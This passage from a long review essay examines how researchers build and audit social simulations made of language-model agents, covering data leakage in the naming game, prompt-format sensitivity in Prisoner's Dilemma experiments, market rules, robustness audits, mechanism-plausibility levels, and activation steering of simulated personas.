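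De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) added agents to a network one at a time and told each newcomer how many friends everyone had. A few agents became very popular, and many had few friends. The auditors hid the numbers and had each newcomer chat with every existing member before choosing up to three friends, and the same pattern appeared. In both versions the number of agents with k friends fell roughly as 1/k^α. When α is 2, agents with ten times as many friends are a hundred times rarer. α was 1.90 in the original and 2.13 in the redesign, a difference that chance could easily produce. The redesign needs a conversation between every pair of agents, so the auditors stopped at 300 agents, which took 44,850 conversations. The original's 2,500 agents would have needed more than three million. A network of 300 has few popular members, so the test could miss a real difference between the two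 versions.

### Do the agents already know the ending?

The agents that cited Heider had learned about his theory in training. A much-discussed dispute over this kind of data leakage concerns an experiment on social conventions that Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published in *Science Advances* in May 2025. They used the naming game, a standard experiment that researchers have run with both people and simple programs. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, describe the design:

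1. The program pairs two agents at random.
2. Each agent picks a symbol from a short list, such as F and J, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the symbols match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to each agent's history and pairs the agents with new partners.

The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds against "Player 2" and asks the agent to maximise its own points. It doesn't mention a population, and agents aren't rewarded for agreement across the whole group. Even so, populations of Llama and Claude agents converged on one symbol. The researchers reported that a small minority of agents committed to another symbol could overturn an established convention, as happens in experiments with people. They also found what they call collective bias, where agents that showed no preference between symbols when tested alone still favoured some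 symbols as a group.

Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections. First, after two agents match, the code trims each agent's list of symbols to the one that matched, which makes another match on that symbol more likely whatever the language model does. Second, the models' training data probably includes accounts of coordination games, in which players gain by making the same choice. The agents could be adapting to one another as people do, or reproducing those accounts. The outcome would look the same either way, so the two explanations are "observationally equivalent".

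To see what the models knew, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 of them, ten times each. They asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating the successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the symbols would help, because a model could still recognize the game from its structure. A completely new game would help, but it would have to be worth studying, and researchers would still have to show that people play it the same way. Barrie and Törnberg consider the problem intractable unless researchers control the training data.

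*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the trimming rule as a standard part of the naming game. The rule helps to explain why a pair agrees, but not why a population does, since different pairs will first agree on different symbols. Suppose half of a large population has settled on F and half on J. Each agent then matches its partner half the time and averages 25 points a round, compared with 100 under a shared convention. If every agent always uses the first symbol that worked for it, the population stays divided.

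They make a similar argument about leakage. They asked eight models, five times each, whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent acting on that answer and the advice the models gave would keep repeating its first successful choice. That would prevent consensus in a population, so the models' answers and advice can't explain why the populations reached it.

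This is a good answer to the claim that the agents were acting out an ending they had read about, but a weaker objection remains. The agents may have learned from text to favour whatever has worked recently and to change when it stops working. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this and call it a natural inference from the prompt. But the original naming-game models had already shown that simple rules can lead a population to consensus. If the agents are following such a rule, the consensus does emerge, in the same sense as segregation in Schelling's model, but the language model adds little to what the older models had shown.

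Their other findings are harder to attribute to leakage. Once everyone uses the same symbol, the textbook advice is to keep using it, yet committed minorities changed the convention. Even without a committed minority, consensus broke down in some populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents, and the group moved to another symbol. It is hard to think of a published result those agents could have copied.

Collective bias differed between models, which also counts against a shared source in the literature. It could still come from training in a broader sense. Suppose a model picks F and J equally often when it has no history, but slightly favours J after a failed round. A test of single agents without memories would miss this, and thousands of interactions would amplify it. This wouldn't be data leakage, because the result wasn't in the training data, but it would be just as much of a problem for someone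 studying how people form conventions.

The two sides agree that contamination is a real problem and may make some experiments impossible. In informal tests in early 2024, Flint Ashery and colleagues had models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. Most of the models said they had based their choices on the existing literature, so the researchers preferred a game in which no symbol is the right answer. The audit gives some support to this choice, since the six models recognised 95% of the bargaining studies but only 63% of the coordination games.

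Testing what a model has learned can't show whether an agent used that knowledge. Comparing agents that have the knowledge with agents that don't would be a better test. The study that predicted the results of 70 survey experiments could make a similar comparison, because some of those experiments were not yet public when GPT-4's training ended. This is harder for classic patterns such as conventions and segregation, which have been in print for decades. *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data shouldn't include experiments devised later. That data would also contain nothing about social media, so such a model would suit only some questions.

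### One persona in three layouts

Other choices in a simulation seem to carry no information about the expected result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices in two simulations.

The first was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the persona, Ye and colleagues told agents to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns to exploit in their opponent. They wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a small table, and ran 30 games with each.

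Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph, while the difference for DeepSeek V3.2 was about one point. A fuller study by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly revised figures for all the versions.

| Model | Change in cooperation, paragraph to list | Change in cooperation, paragraph to table |
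|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The wording differs slightly, because the list makes staying "strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, while the paragraph mentions competing only in passing. But the table also includes that separate instruction, and agents given the table cooperated 97% of the time, so the wording can't be the whole explanation and the layout must have mattered. A researcher's conclusion about whether GPT-5.2 agents cooperate when told to look for weaknesses would therefore depend on whether the prompt happened to be a paragraph or a list.

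Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the same game in moral terms, as fairness against exploitation, raised cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 19 points. Ye and colleagues also showed agents the game's history in four formats, as a table or in sentences, each with or without summary statistics. The format changed cooperation by at most 6 points for GPT-5.2 and had no statistically significant effect on the other three models.

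Layout can have a larger effect when agents play each other. Ye and colleagues also had each agent play four fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the opponent's last move. Against these, going from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 points when two agents with the same layout played each other. This could happen if, for example, an agent has a 5% chance of defecting in any round and never cooperates again once its opponent has defected. Against a program that always cooperates, it cooperates in 95% of rounds. When two such agents meet, there is only a 36% chance that both are still cooperating after ten rounds (0.95²⁰).

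The change from paragraph to table showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 59 points against the programs and about one point between agents. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction can dampen a difference as well as magnify it. Their figures also suggest another factor. Against the program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. That is the largest gap possible, so the agents with the table must have defected in practically every round, including the first. Yet two agents with the table almost always cooperated with each other. Agents have nothing to react to in the first round, so something else must differ between the two kinds of game, perhaps the way the prompt describes the opponent.

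### An echo chamber

In the second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, agents read recent posts from their neighbours in a network and chose whether to post, repost, reply or do nothing. Ye and colleagues then measured how often reposts and replies went to someone on the same side.

The simulations started with three networks that differed only slightly in how many like-minded agents were linked. In the least clustered network, 46% of interactions stayed within one side, compared with 54% in the other two. So if an echo chamber means that most interactions stay on one side, it appeared in two networks and not in the third. The share of interactions that stayed within one side also depended on which agents held the best-connected positions. It was 76% when supporters of regulation held them and 69% when opponents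 did.

In the fuller study, the team also rewrote the personas from bulleted lists into prose. Across the two versions, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action 99.7% of the time but picked the same person to repost or reply to only 55% of the time. With prose, they interacted with the other side more often, which lowered stance assortativity by 0.19. This measure is 0 when agents mix at random and 1 when they interact only with their own side. It fell by 0.04 for Gemini and did not change significantly for Claude and DeepSeek. The two versions differ in more than layout, because the list gives an agent's opinion as a number from −2 to 2 while the prose puts it into words.

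The team's two papers disagree about some of the other settings. In the first, letting GPT-5.2 agents see ten posts at a time instead of five raised assortativity by 0.030. In the second, the same change raised it by only 0.001, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.021. The first paper found no significant effect from how often agents were active, while the second found one in all four models. Both papers used 30 runs for each version. The first did not correct for multiple comparisons, so its result for the number of posts may be due to chance. Small effects seem to need replication even when they come from a robustness study.

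### The rules of the market

Ye and colleagues mostly varied what agents read. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the agents and their incentives the same and varied the trading rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period, and each trade created a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The largest possible total gain was 120, from three trades ((100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65)). Four models played ten markets of five periods under each of five sets of rules.

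| Market | How agents trade | Share of possible gain | Trades per period | Buyers' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed offer, and the program matches the best ones | 88.6% | 2.55 | Under half |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive one by one and accept an offer, make one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 | Under half |
| Posted-offer market | Sellers name prices, and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 | 83.7% |
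| Posted-bid market | Buyers name prices, and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 | About half |

The call market did best, probably because the program does most of the matching. The double auction had nearly as many trades but a much smaller gain, perhaps partly because the wrong people traded. For example, if the buyer who values the good at 50 gets to the cheapest seller first, three trades can still take place, but the total gain is at most 100. In the two markets with posted prices, the side that set the prices gave most of the gain to the other side.

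Which rules worked better also depended on the model. The double auction did better than bargaining with three of the four models (81% to 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but bargaining did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash (81% to 35%). Chupilkin had no human traders for comparison and says the figures are not estimates of how human markets behave. The experiment is very small, but a larger artificial society has many more such rules, about who meets whom and who speaks first, which researchers often treat as technical details.

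### Auditing a simulation

We should expect market rules to make a difference, since real markets have rules too, but the format of a persona has no counterpart in the world. Ye and colleagues build their scheme for robustness audits around this distinction. These audits test whether a simulation's conclusion holds under reasonable changes in its design and wording.

They list 13 kinds of choice to vary. Eight concern the design, such as the model, the agents' memory, who can see whom and the size of the population. Five concern how the same design appears to the model, such as layout, word choice and the order of instructions. For each study, the researcher fills in a "Social Simulation Audit Card" in five steps:

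1. State the claim and what would have to stay the same for it to hold, such as the direction of an effect.
2. List the choices to vary, and decide whether each stands for a real social condition or is only a matter of implementation.
3. Fix the alternatives, models, number of runs and pass mark before looking at any results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each change.
5. Call the claim robust, limited in scope, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

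By this scheme, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate is implementation-sensitive, because using a bulleted list reverses it. The claim that echo chambers form is limited in scope, because it depends on how clustered the network is initially, as it might among people. A claim that double auctions beat bargaining would fail when the researcher changed the model, and real markets don't differ from one another in that way.

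The second step leaves room for argument. Ye and colleagues treat the number of posts an agent sees in their echo chamber as an implementation detail, but a researcher studying feed design would call it the main variable. They answer that relevance depends on the claim. That is reasonable, but a researcher could then excuse an awkward result by calling the choice behind it a social condition. This is harder if researchers classify their choices before seeing the results, as the third step requires them to do with the pass mark.

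Ye and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that every method is sensitive to its details, including surveys and older agent-based models. They agree, but note that other fields have developed routines for handling this, such as rerunning an analysis under every defensible set of choices. Simulations with language models need their own routines because wording offers so many more ways to vary a study.

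Another objection is that language models aren't people, so even a robust simulation can only suggest hypotheses. For this reason, Ye and colleagues set the lowest standard for exploratory studies, a higher one for studies that claim to explain why something happens, and the highest for those that advise on policy. They point out that people already use such simulations to evaluate policies. That is a good reason to demand audits, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a robust simulation can still be wrong. If agents follow others too readily, as Feng and colleagues found, a conclusion that depends on this fault could hold under every change of wording and model. Ye and colleagues accept that researchers must check separately whether the agents behave like people.

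The last objection is that these audits cost too much. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can audit only the choices most likely to affect their claim, and report which ones they left out. The cost depends mostly on whether researchers vary choices one at a time. Suppose a team tries one alternative for each of the 12 choices other than the model, and runs each version 30 times on each of four models. Changing one choice at a time gives 13 versions, including the original, and 1,560 runs. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with 20 model calls per game, would need 31,200 calls. The echo chamber, where about 30 of the 100 agents are active in each of the 15 rounds, would need about 700,000. Testing every combination of the 12 choices would take 491,520 runs, or more than 220 million calls for the echo chamber. Most research groups could afford to change one choice at a time, but they would miss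 any problem that appears only when two choices change together.

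## Does growing a pattern with language-model agents explain it?

Epstein's motto is that nobody has explained how a pattern emerged without growing it. Language models don't undermine that claim, because it applies only to people who failed to grow the pattern. But Epstein expected researchers to then choose between rival models by asking whose rules better described real people. Nobody can write down the rule that turns a finished prompt into a language-model agent's action, so researchers have no rule to judge for that step.

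### What the modeller can't point to

Liu and colleagues' study of segregation, for example, simulated a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, where each agent is a household with a racial label in its profile. Before they added any rule about whom households want to live near, white households left at a rate of 5.8% per half-year and Black households at 3.4%. The households may have been reacting to one another's departures, as agents in Schelling's model do. Or the language models may have been repeating a familiar pattern, since their training text surely includes a great deal about white families leaving mixed neighbourhoods. Schelling's model did not raise this possibility because its agents had no knowledge of America. If the language models were repeating the pattern, the simulation reproduced white flight from training text instead of growing it from the agents' interactions.

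It is also harder to trace a pattern to its cause when the agents are language models. In Bass's model of how products spread, stronger advertising makes early sales come sooner, and stronger word of mouth steepens the sales curve later on. In the language-model version that Zeng and colleagues imagine, Novy the enthusiast might tell Stony the sceptic that the product worked well last week and that Stony saw it happen. Stony has no such memory but might buy the product anyway. The sales curve would rise a little, and nobody could tell from it whether Stony had been persuaded or had stopped acting in character.

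### Can an explanation leave the agents unexplained?

One reply is that an explanation can be given at the level of interactions between agents. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) point out that no explanation goes all the way down to atoms. Modellers choose a level and treat what lies below it as a black box. If polarisation on a simulated platform falls whenever the modeller stops showing popular posts first and changes nothing else, the modeller can say that the ranking caused some of the polarisation in that simulation, without knowing why any agent wrote what it wrote.

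I find this reply convincing for claims about the simulation, provided that the interactions actually produce the pattern. Extending it to people also requires assuming that they react to a ranked feed roughly as the agents do.

Another reply is that human subjects are opaque too. An observer who sees someone avoid eye contact and notices their hands shaking concludes that they are anxious. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody else can observe the anxiety itself, which psychologists call a hypothetical construct. Economists likewise infer preferences from purchases, then use those preferences to explain purchases. If hidden causes don't rule out explanations of people, it seems unfair to reject agents for having them.

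But when a researcher studies people, the hidden process is the one the researcher wants to learn about, whereas in a simulation a different process stands in for it, so the researcher also has to justify the substitution. Zhao and colleagues make this point with a distinction borrowed from the philosopher Frances Egan. The network computes a probability for each possible next token. The modeller interprets its output as representing a conservative voter, and the computation does not make that interpretation correct.

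Language models have one advantage over people as research subjects, because researchers can run the same agent again with one sentence of its input changed, or change the numbers inside the network.

### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

Zhao and colleagues propose a scale that separates producing a pattern from explaining it. They describe a model as four parts:

M = (S, T, I, E)

S is the simulation, meaning its agents, environment and rules for updating them. T is the target, the pattern the modeller wants to produce, defined clearly enough that others can check whether it appeared. I is the modeller's intent, which includes a hypothesis about what produces the target and a mapping from parts of the simulation to parts of the world. E is evidence that bears on the other three. Each level of the scale adds one of these four elements.

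| Level | Parts | What the model offers | Zhao and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | A toy or a sandbox | Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours |
| 1 | S, T | A way to produce the pattern | Language models playing strategy games as a benchmark |
| 2 | S, T, I | An account of how the pattern could arise | Schelling's segregation model |
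| 3 | S, T, I, E | An account with some support | The Anasazi model |

An invented project, a simulated social media platform, illustrates the levels. At level 0, a team lets language-model agents post, reply and share, and watches what happens. The team reaches level 1 by defining polarisation as a clustering of sentiment scores over time and adjusting the simulation until the clusters appear. Human judges find the conversations believable. At this level the team may write prompts that force the result, because it claims only that the simulation can produce the pattern. The polarisation could come from the prompts, the network, the feed or some combination.

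At level 2, the team proposes that agents engage with posts that match their starting views, and that the feed amplifies this by showing the posts with the most engagement. It states that the agents represent users and the simulated feed represents a real one. Switching off the ranking now tests the proposal, because the team has said what it expects the ranking to do. The team should also say whether each instruction in the prompt represents something in the world or only produces the right output, and acknowledge that it assumes the training text contains the relevant facts about human behaviour.

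At level 3, the team takes the agents' opinions from a survey of one region and copies a real platform's documented ranking rule. It also shows that weakening the ranking reduces polarisation, in line with earlier research on people.

The order matters because survey data can't support an explanation if the simulation has no target and no mapping. Level 3 is also a matter of degree, with no end point. Zhao and colleagues use Ω for an imaginary top level, where no doubt remains that the simulation works as the world does. No model can reach it, partly because each confirmed mechanism raises new questions about what lies beneath it. If polarisation turns out to depend on people sharing posts they agree with, we can still ask why they share them. A failed test also can't show which of a model's many assumptions was wrong.

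Zhao and colleagues don't regard a low level as a fault. Conway's game was interesting without a target. At a higher level, the modeller has made more claims that could turn out to be false, but those claims aren't necessarily right. For example, their checklist has the Anasazi model at level 3, with the hypothesis that environmental change drove the population, and they credit the simulation with reproducing the abandonment of the valley. In Epstein's account, however, some simulated households stayed, and he concluded that the environment could not be the whole explanation. Schelling's model is only at level 2 because its thresholds didn't come from a survey. Clark's version, which uses real American preferences, would presumably rank higher, even though the mechanism is the same.

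The scale has proved hard to apply. Two reviewers independently rated 15 studies of language-model societies, and their agreement was poor (weighted kappa 0.21). They often couldn't tell whether a study's target was the behaviour of an agent or of the society. In a second round they rated the two separately, and agreement rose to 0.50 for agents but only to 0.26 for societies. Both gave Smallville's individual agents level 3, but for the village one gave level 3 and the other level 1. The researchers then turned the scale into a checklist, which seems a better use for it.

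The confusion that defeated the reviewers is also common in the studies. Zhao and colleagues found it in the fake-news simulation that told its agents to show confirmation bias. The study drew conclusions about how false stories spread through a population from evidence that concerned only an agent's ability to reason about a false story and share it. A working agent is only the starting point for such a claim, much as a program without bugs is the starting point for a rule-defined simulation.

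Zhao and colleagues also leave each field to decide how much evidence is enough, which may take a while. Argyle, Busby and Gubler observe in *AI All The Way Down* that social scientists have no shared standard even for the narrow task of showing that a language model makes a realistic conversation partner.

### Why a matching pattern can't forecast an untried change

Zhao and colleagues use a barometer to separate prediction from explanation. A barometer helps to predict rain, but nobody can stop the rain by moving its needle. Prediction needs only a reliable connection between what we observe now and what comes later. To change the outcome, as Conte and Paolucci argued, we need to know what produces it.

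Suppose a platform that shows popular posts first has a polarisation score of 60, and two simulations both reproduce it. The agents' personas account for 20 points in the first simulation and 50 in the second, and the feed accounts for the rest. With the newest posts first instead, the first simulation forecasts a score of 20 and the second a score of 50. More data from the current feed can't show which forecast is right, because both simulations give 60 there.

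A level 1 model gives no reason to prefer either forecast. Zhao and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a simulation to test an untried policy is making a claim about which parts cause the outcome, even if they don't say so. They object that researchers often validate a simulation by how believable it looks, then use it as if they had established what causes the outcome.

A good record of past predictions can support a new forecast even without a mechanism. GPT-4 has predicted the results of survey experiments well enough that someone planning a similar one has good reason to consult it, even though nobody knows how it arrives at its answers. That reason weakens as the new case becomes less like the old ones. Forecasts about changing a platform's feed for everyone have little record behind them, because very few platforms have made such a change and published the results.

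Zhao and colleagues cite the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, who examined three decades of simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found practically no successful empirical applications. Modellers sometimes defend their work by saying that all models simplify. Arnold accepts this defence only when researchers can distinguish the causes a model isolates from everything else at work in the real case, because otherwise nobody can test the simplification.

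### Adding one sentence and watching the society

Liu and colleagues tried to identify causes by experiment. Their method, RePair, is similar to switching single rules on and off, as Epstein and Axtell did in Sugarscape, but it uses plain English. The researchers write a possible cause as one sentence, add it to every agent's profile, and compare the run with one that has the same model, background wording and starting conditions but lacks the sentence. They state in advance which way the outcome should move. Then they repeat the comparison with different models and wordings, and average the differences.

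The segregation study tested each of eight sentences in 12 such comparisons. The outcome was the gap between white and Black households' rates of leaving over twenty half-year periods.

| What the added sentence expressed | White households leaving | Black households leaving | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no sentence added) | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| Prejudice against the other group | 12.7% | 5.9% | 6.8 |
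| Dislike of being in the minority | 11.2% | 5.2% | 6.0 |
| Attraction to one's own group | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9 |
| Expectation that similar neighbours will leave | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 |
| Good opinion of new neighbours after meeting them | 5.4% | 3.3% | 2.2 |
| Reliance on neighbours to look after the block | 4.8% | 2.5% | 2.2 |
| Attachment to the house and street | 3.5% | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| Wish for children to grow up in a mixed area | 3.8% | 3.1% | 0.7 |

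Liu and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding. All four sentences expected to widen the gap did so. Of the four expected to narrow it, only the one expressing a wish for a mixed area had an effect clearly distinguishable from zero.

The sentence about being in the minority said that each family would rather not live where most neighbours were of another kind. The block started out 70% white, so at first this gave Black households a reason to leave and most white households none. Yet the white rate rose by 5.4 points and the Black rate by only 1.8. The models may partly have been following the sentence literally, because new arrivals were half white and half Black, and white households could have ended up in the minority later. But the models may also have supplied some of the history of white flight themselves. The researchers don't know how the models interpreted the sentence.

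Liu and colleagues therefore also read the records of what the agents did. The sentence about thinking better of new neighbours was expected to work by increasing contact, but agents who received it directed 34% of their main actions at neighbours, compared with 43% for agents who did not.

Another of their simulations bears on the claim that interactions between agents can explain a pattern. Sixteen agents played a game in groups of four, choosing how many credits to put into a shared project. After each of the five rounds, they saw what their group had contributed and moved to a new group. Fowler and Christakis had found, in an analysis of experiments with people, that generosity spreads from group to group in such games. When Liu and colleagues told agents that they tend to do what people around them do, average contributions rose by 1.76 credits, from 5.93. Most of that rise can't have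 come from interaction, because in the first round, before anyone had seen anyone else's contribution, agents told this already gave 7.3 credits, compared with 5.7 for agents who weren't. Someone who saw only the overall average could mistake the rise for generosity spreading. Some generosity may still have spread in later rounds, and Liu and colleagues say that testing this would require changing what the agents can see.

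In a third simulation, four agents discussed a question until they agreed. Telling them to say what they really thought raised the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2, but their opinions stayed near the middle. In a fourth, agents could pay to punish those who contributed too little, an option that keeps contributions high among people. A sentence that made agents willing to spend money to make a point increased punishments by 15.6 per run, from the usual 6.7, and the share of decisions in which agents contributed anything fell by 2.7 percentage points. Even without that sentence, 52% of punishments went to agents who had contributed at least their group's average.

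Across the four simulations, 12 of 23 sentences had effects whose 90% intervals lay entirely on the predicted side of zero. If none of the sentences had any effect, we would expect about one such result by chance. So the method can detect effects, but some of the sentences are close to instructions, and their effects teach us little about society. For example, telling agents to take whatever option leaves them the most credits cut the share of decisions to contribute by 78.6 percentage points.

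The results also depend on wording. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a sentence about disliking unequal outcomes, and half moved contributions in the opposite direction to the prediction. Moving a sentence about matching others' contributions from the end of the profile to near the beginning cut its effect from 12.0 points to about 4. The researchers average over many versions to avoid mistaking the effect of one phrasing for a cause. They present the method as a way to screen explanations before testing them on people.

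### Reading and steering the model

Changing an agent through the text it is given is indirect, because the model has to interpret that text. Some researchers intervene inside the network instead. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which later layers use. Activations carry information about the situation the text describes, including things that might affect a decision.

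*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares two ways of using activations with ordinary prompting, in Llama 3.3 70B. The first is a probe, a simple formula that scores how far an activation points in a chosen direction:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. To steer the agent, the researchers add a multiple of that direction to the activation:

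h′ = h + λŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and λ sets the strength. The other tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a list of 65,536 features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Another language model has labelled the features in English, and researchers can turn individual ones up or down.

In one task, agents chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a prize, whose size varied. Someone indifferent to risk would switch to the gamble when the prize reaches 100 tokens.

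| Method | Prize at which agents switched to the gamble |
|---|---|
| No intervention | About 125 |
| Prompt calling the agent "barely" risk-taking | No change |
| Prompt calling the agent "slightly" risk-taking | 20 to 25 |
| Six worked examples with reasoning, in any mix of bold and cautious | 97 to 101 |
| Risk features turned up moderately | Gradually, from about 75 |
| Risk features turned up further | 65 to 70 |
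| Probe | Any chosen value from about 30 to 200, missing by about 2 on average |

At a prize of 20, the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a single word in the prompt turned a cautious agent into a reckless one. The probe allows more gradual adjustment of the agent's risk-taking.

Prompting worked better in other tasks. In the ultimatum game, worked examples shifted the lowest offer agents would accept in steps between about 10 and 40 tokens out of 100. When agents listed uses for a brick, asking them to reason first raised their creativity scores by 1.52, while turning up the creativity features lowered the scores by 0.23.

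The tools for reading activations gave mixed results. In the gambling task, one of the most active features was for decisions that compare numbers and probabilities, as we would expect. Another was for refusing an unethical request, and the brick task activated a feature for the Russian word for brick. An active feature is a hint about what the model is processing, but the researchers warn that it may not be the reason for the choice.

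The probe's direction is ambiguous too. To train it, the researchers varied the prize, recorded the same agent's choices, and labelled the gambles as risk-taking. Larger prizes lead to more gambles, so the direction could represent either a taste for risk or a prize worth gambling for. Adding it to the activation would move the switching point in either case, but a researcher simulating nervous investors would need to know which of the two it changes.

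One check is whether a direction found in one game works in others. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) took a direction from the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money and the other has no say. It then applied that direction in the trust game, where an investor hands over money in the hope of a return. Investors put in 16.4% of their money normally, 43.2% with the direction added and 2.8% with it reversed. A direction that carries over to another game is less likely to represent some detail of the original one.

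Steering a model away from a trait doesn't always work as well as steering toward it. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding a direction for altruism raised the average gift in a dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Subtracting the direction had weaker effects, and subtracting more of it made agents give more again.

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, applied similar methods to variables that sociologists use, such as gender, age and the framing of the game. The agents also played the dictator game, and they ran on Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations contain 4,096 numbers. Ma found the direction in which the activation moves when one variable changes, for instance from "male" to "female", and then removed whatever it shared with the other variables' directions. For example, if activations had only two numbers,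 and changing gender moved them by (3, 4) and changing age moved them by (1, 0), removing the part of the gender change that lies along the age direction would leave (0, 4). Ma then added the adjusted directions to the activations while the model was deciding, which substantially altered how the variables related to its decisions.

Rewriting a persona often changes style and content together, so Ma's method gives a cleaner test of how gender affects the model's choice. Ma separates two kinds of validity. Internal representational validity means that a concept such as gender exists inside the model as a direction that affects its computations. External sociological validity means that the model behaves as people do. The method addresses the first, and Ma says that the second needs separate comparisons with people, since a model could have a very clear direction for gender that encodes a stereotype.

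*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* covers only individual agents and leaves groups to future work. A researcher could adjust the same feature in every member of a society and watch the collective outcome, as Liu and colleagues did with sentences. But features overlap, so turning one up can affect others, and turning one up too far makes the model write nonsense.

### Agents without a world

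All these methods look for causes in the agents. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the main cause often lies outside them. They see two mismatches between what researchers build and what those researchers want to learn. First, an agent that plays a role convincingly may still decide differently from the person it represents. Second, a society consists of more than agents sending each other messages, and the same people can behave quite differently under other voting rules, prices, moderation policies or recommendation systems.

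They want researchers to define the environment formally. In a simplified version of their scheme, each step runs as follows:

1. A visibility rule determines what each agent observes.
2. A scheduler picks the agents that may act.
3. The language model produces an action for each of them, given what the agent has observed and its state of mind.
4. The agents' memories and beliefs update.
5. A transition rule changes the environment and the network.

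The modeller also specifies the starting conditions and the rewards or penalties for actions. Smallville's program already does most of this, but Li and Tao want every part in a form that outsiders can inspect and change, with a log of each step. To find out what would happen if a platform limited the spread of false stories, the modeller should change the visibility rule, because telling the agents about the limit in a prompt is a different experiment.

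The starting conditions include what each agent knows. Researchers often introduce a new policy by describing it in every agent's prompt, which assumes that the whole population hears about it on the first day. Real people may hear late, or never. The number of agents also matters. If one person in a thousand is willing to start a protest, a simulation of 100 agents has about a 90% chance of containing no such person.

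Li and Tao consider the objection that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic societies by themselves. They answer that even a perfect copy of a person needs a world that determines what that person can see and do. Their paper reports no experiment, but Chupilkin's markets give the claim some support, since the same agents did much better under some trading rules than under others. Which rules worked better also depended on the language model, so the environment was not the only strong influence.

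The other objection is that a fully specified environment brings back the rigid assumptions of older models. Li and Tao reply that leaving the environment vague only moves the assumptions into prompts and scheduling code, where they are harder to find. I agree, and the same point applies to the block of 32 homes. A critic can delete a written rule that landlords refuse Black tenants and rerun the simulation, but has no rule to delete if the language model learned about such landlords from its training text.

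They concede that if written rules largely determine the result, the agents may only be narrating it. Researchers can check for this by replacing the language model with a simple written strategy, as Dave and colleagues did in their study of AI benchmarks. If the pattern stays the same, the environment is probably enough to explain it, and the modeller can do without the language model.

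## What can these simulations be used for?

A simulation can be useful even if nobody can trace the causes inside it. Researchers looking for study ideas lose little if a simulated result is wrong, as long as they then test it with people, but a company that redesigns a product because of a simulation may lose a lot. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe six uses of increasing ambition. They think researchers can already use simulated people for pilot studies and for exploring new topics. Replicating a human study, or checking whether its result depends on choices of method, is harder. Replacing human participants altogether is hardest, especially where no study with people is possible, as with a trial of a large government policy.

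### Pilots and hypotheses

A pilot study is a small trial run that helps researchers find unclear questions and estimate how large an effect to expect. Simulated participants tend to exaggerate effects, but they may still help find unclear questions.

In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) also automated the search for hypotheses. Their program runs on GPT-4 and needs only a short description of a situation. It builds each study around a structural causal model, a set of equations describing which variables affect which.

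1. GPT-4 lists the people involved, an outcome to measure and some possible causes.
2. The program writes these as a causal model and chooses several values for each cause.
3. It creates agents for every combination of values and puts the values into their prompts.
4. The agents talk in turn until another call to GPT-4 judges that the conversation is over, or until they have made 20 statements.
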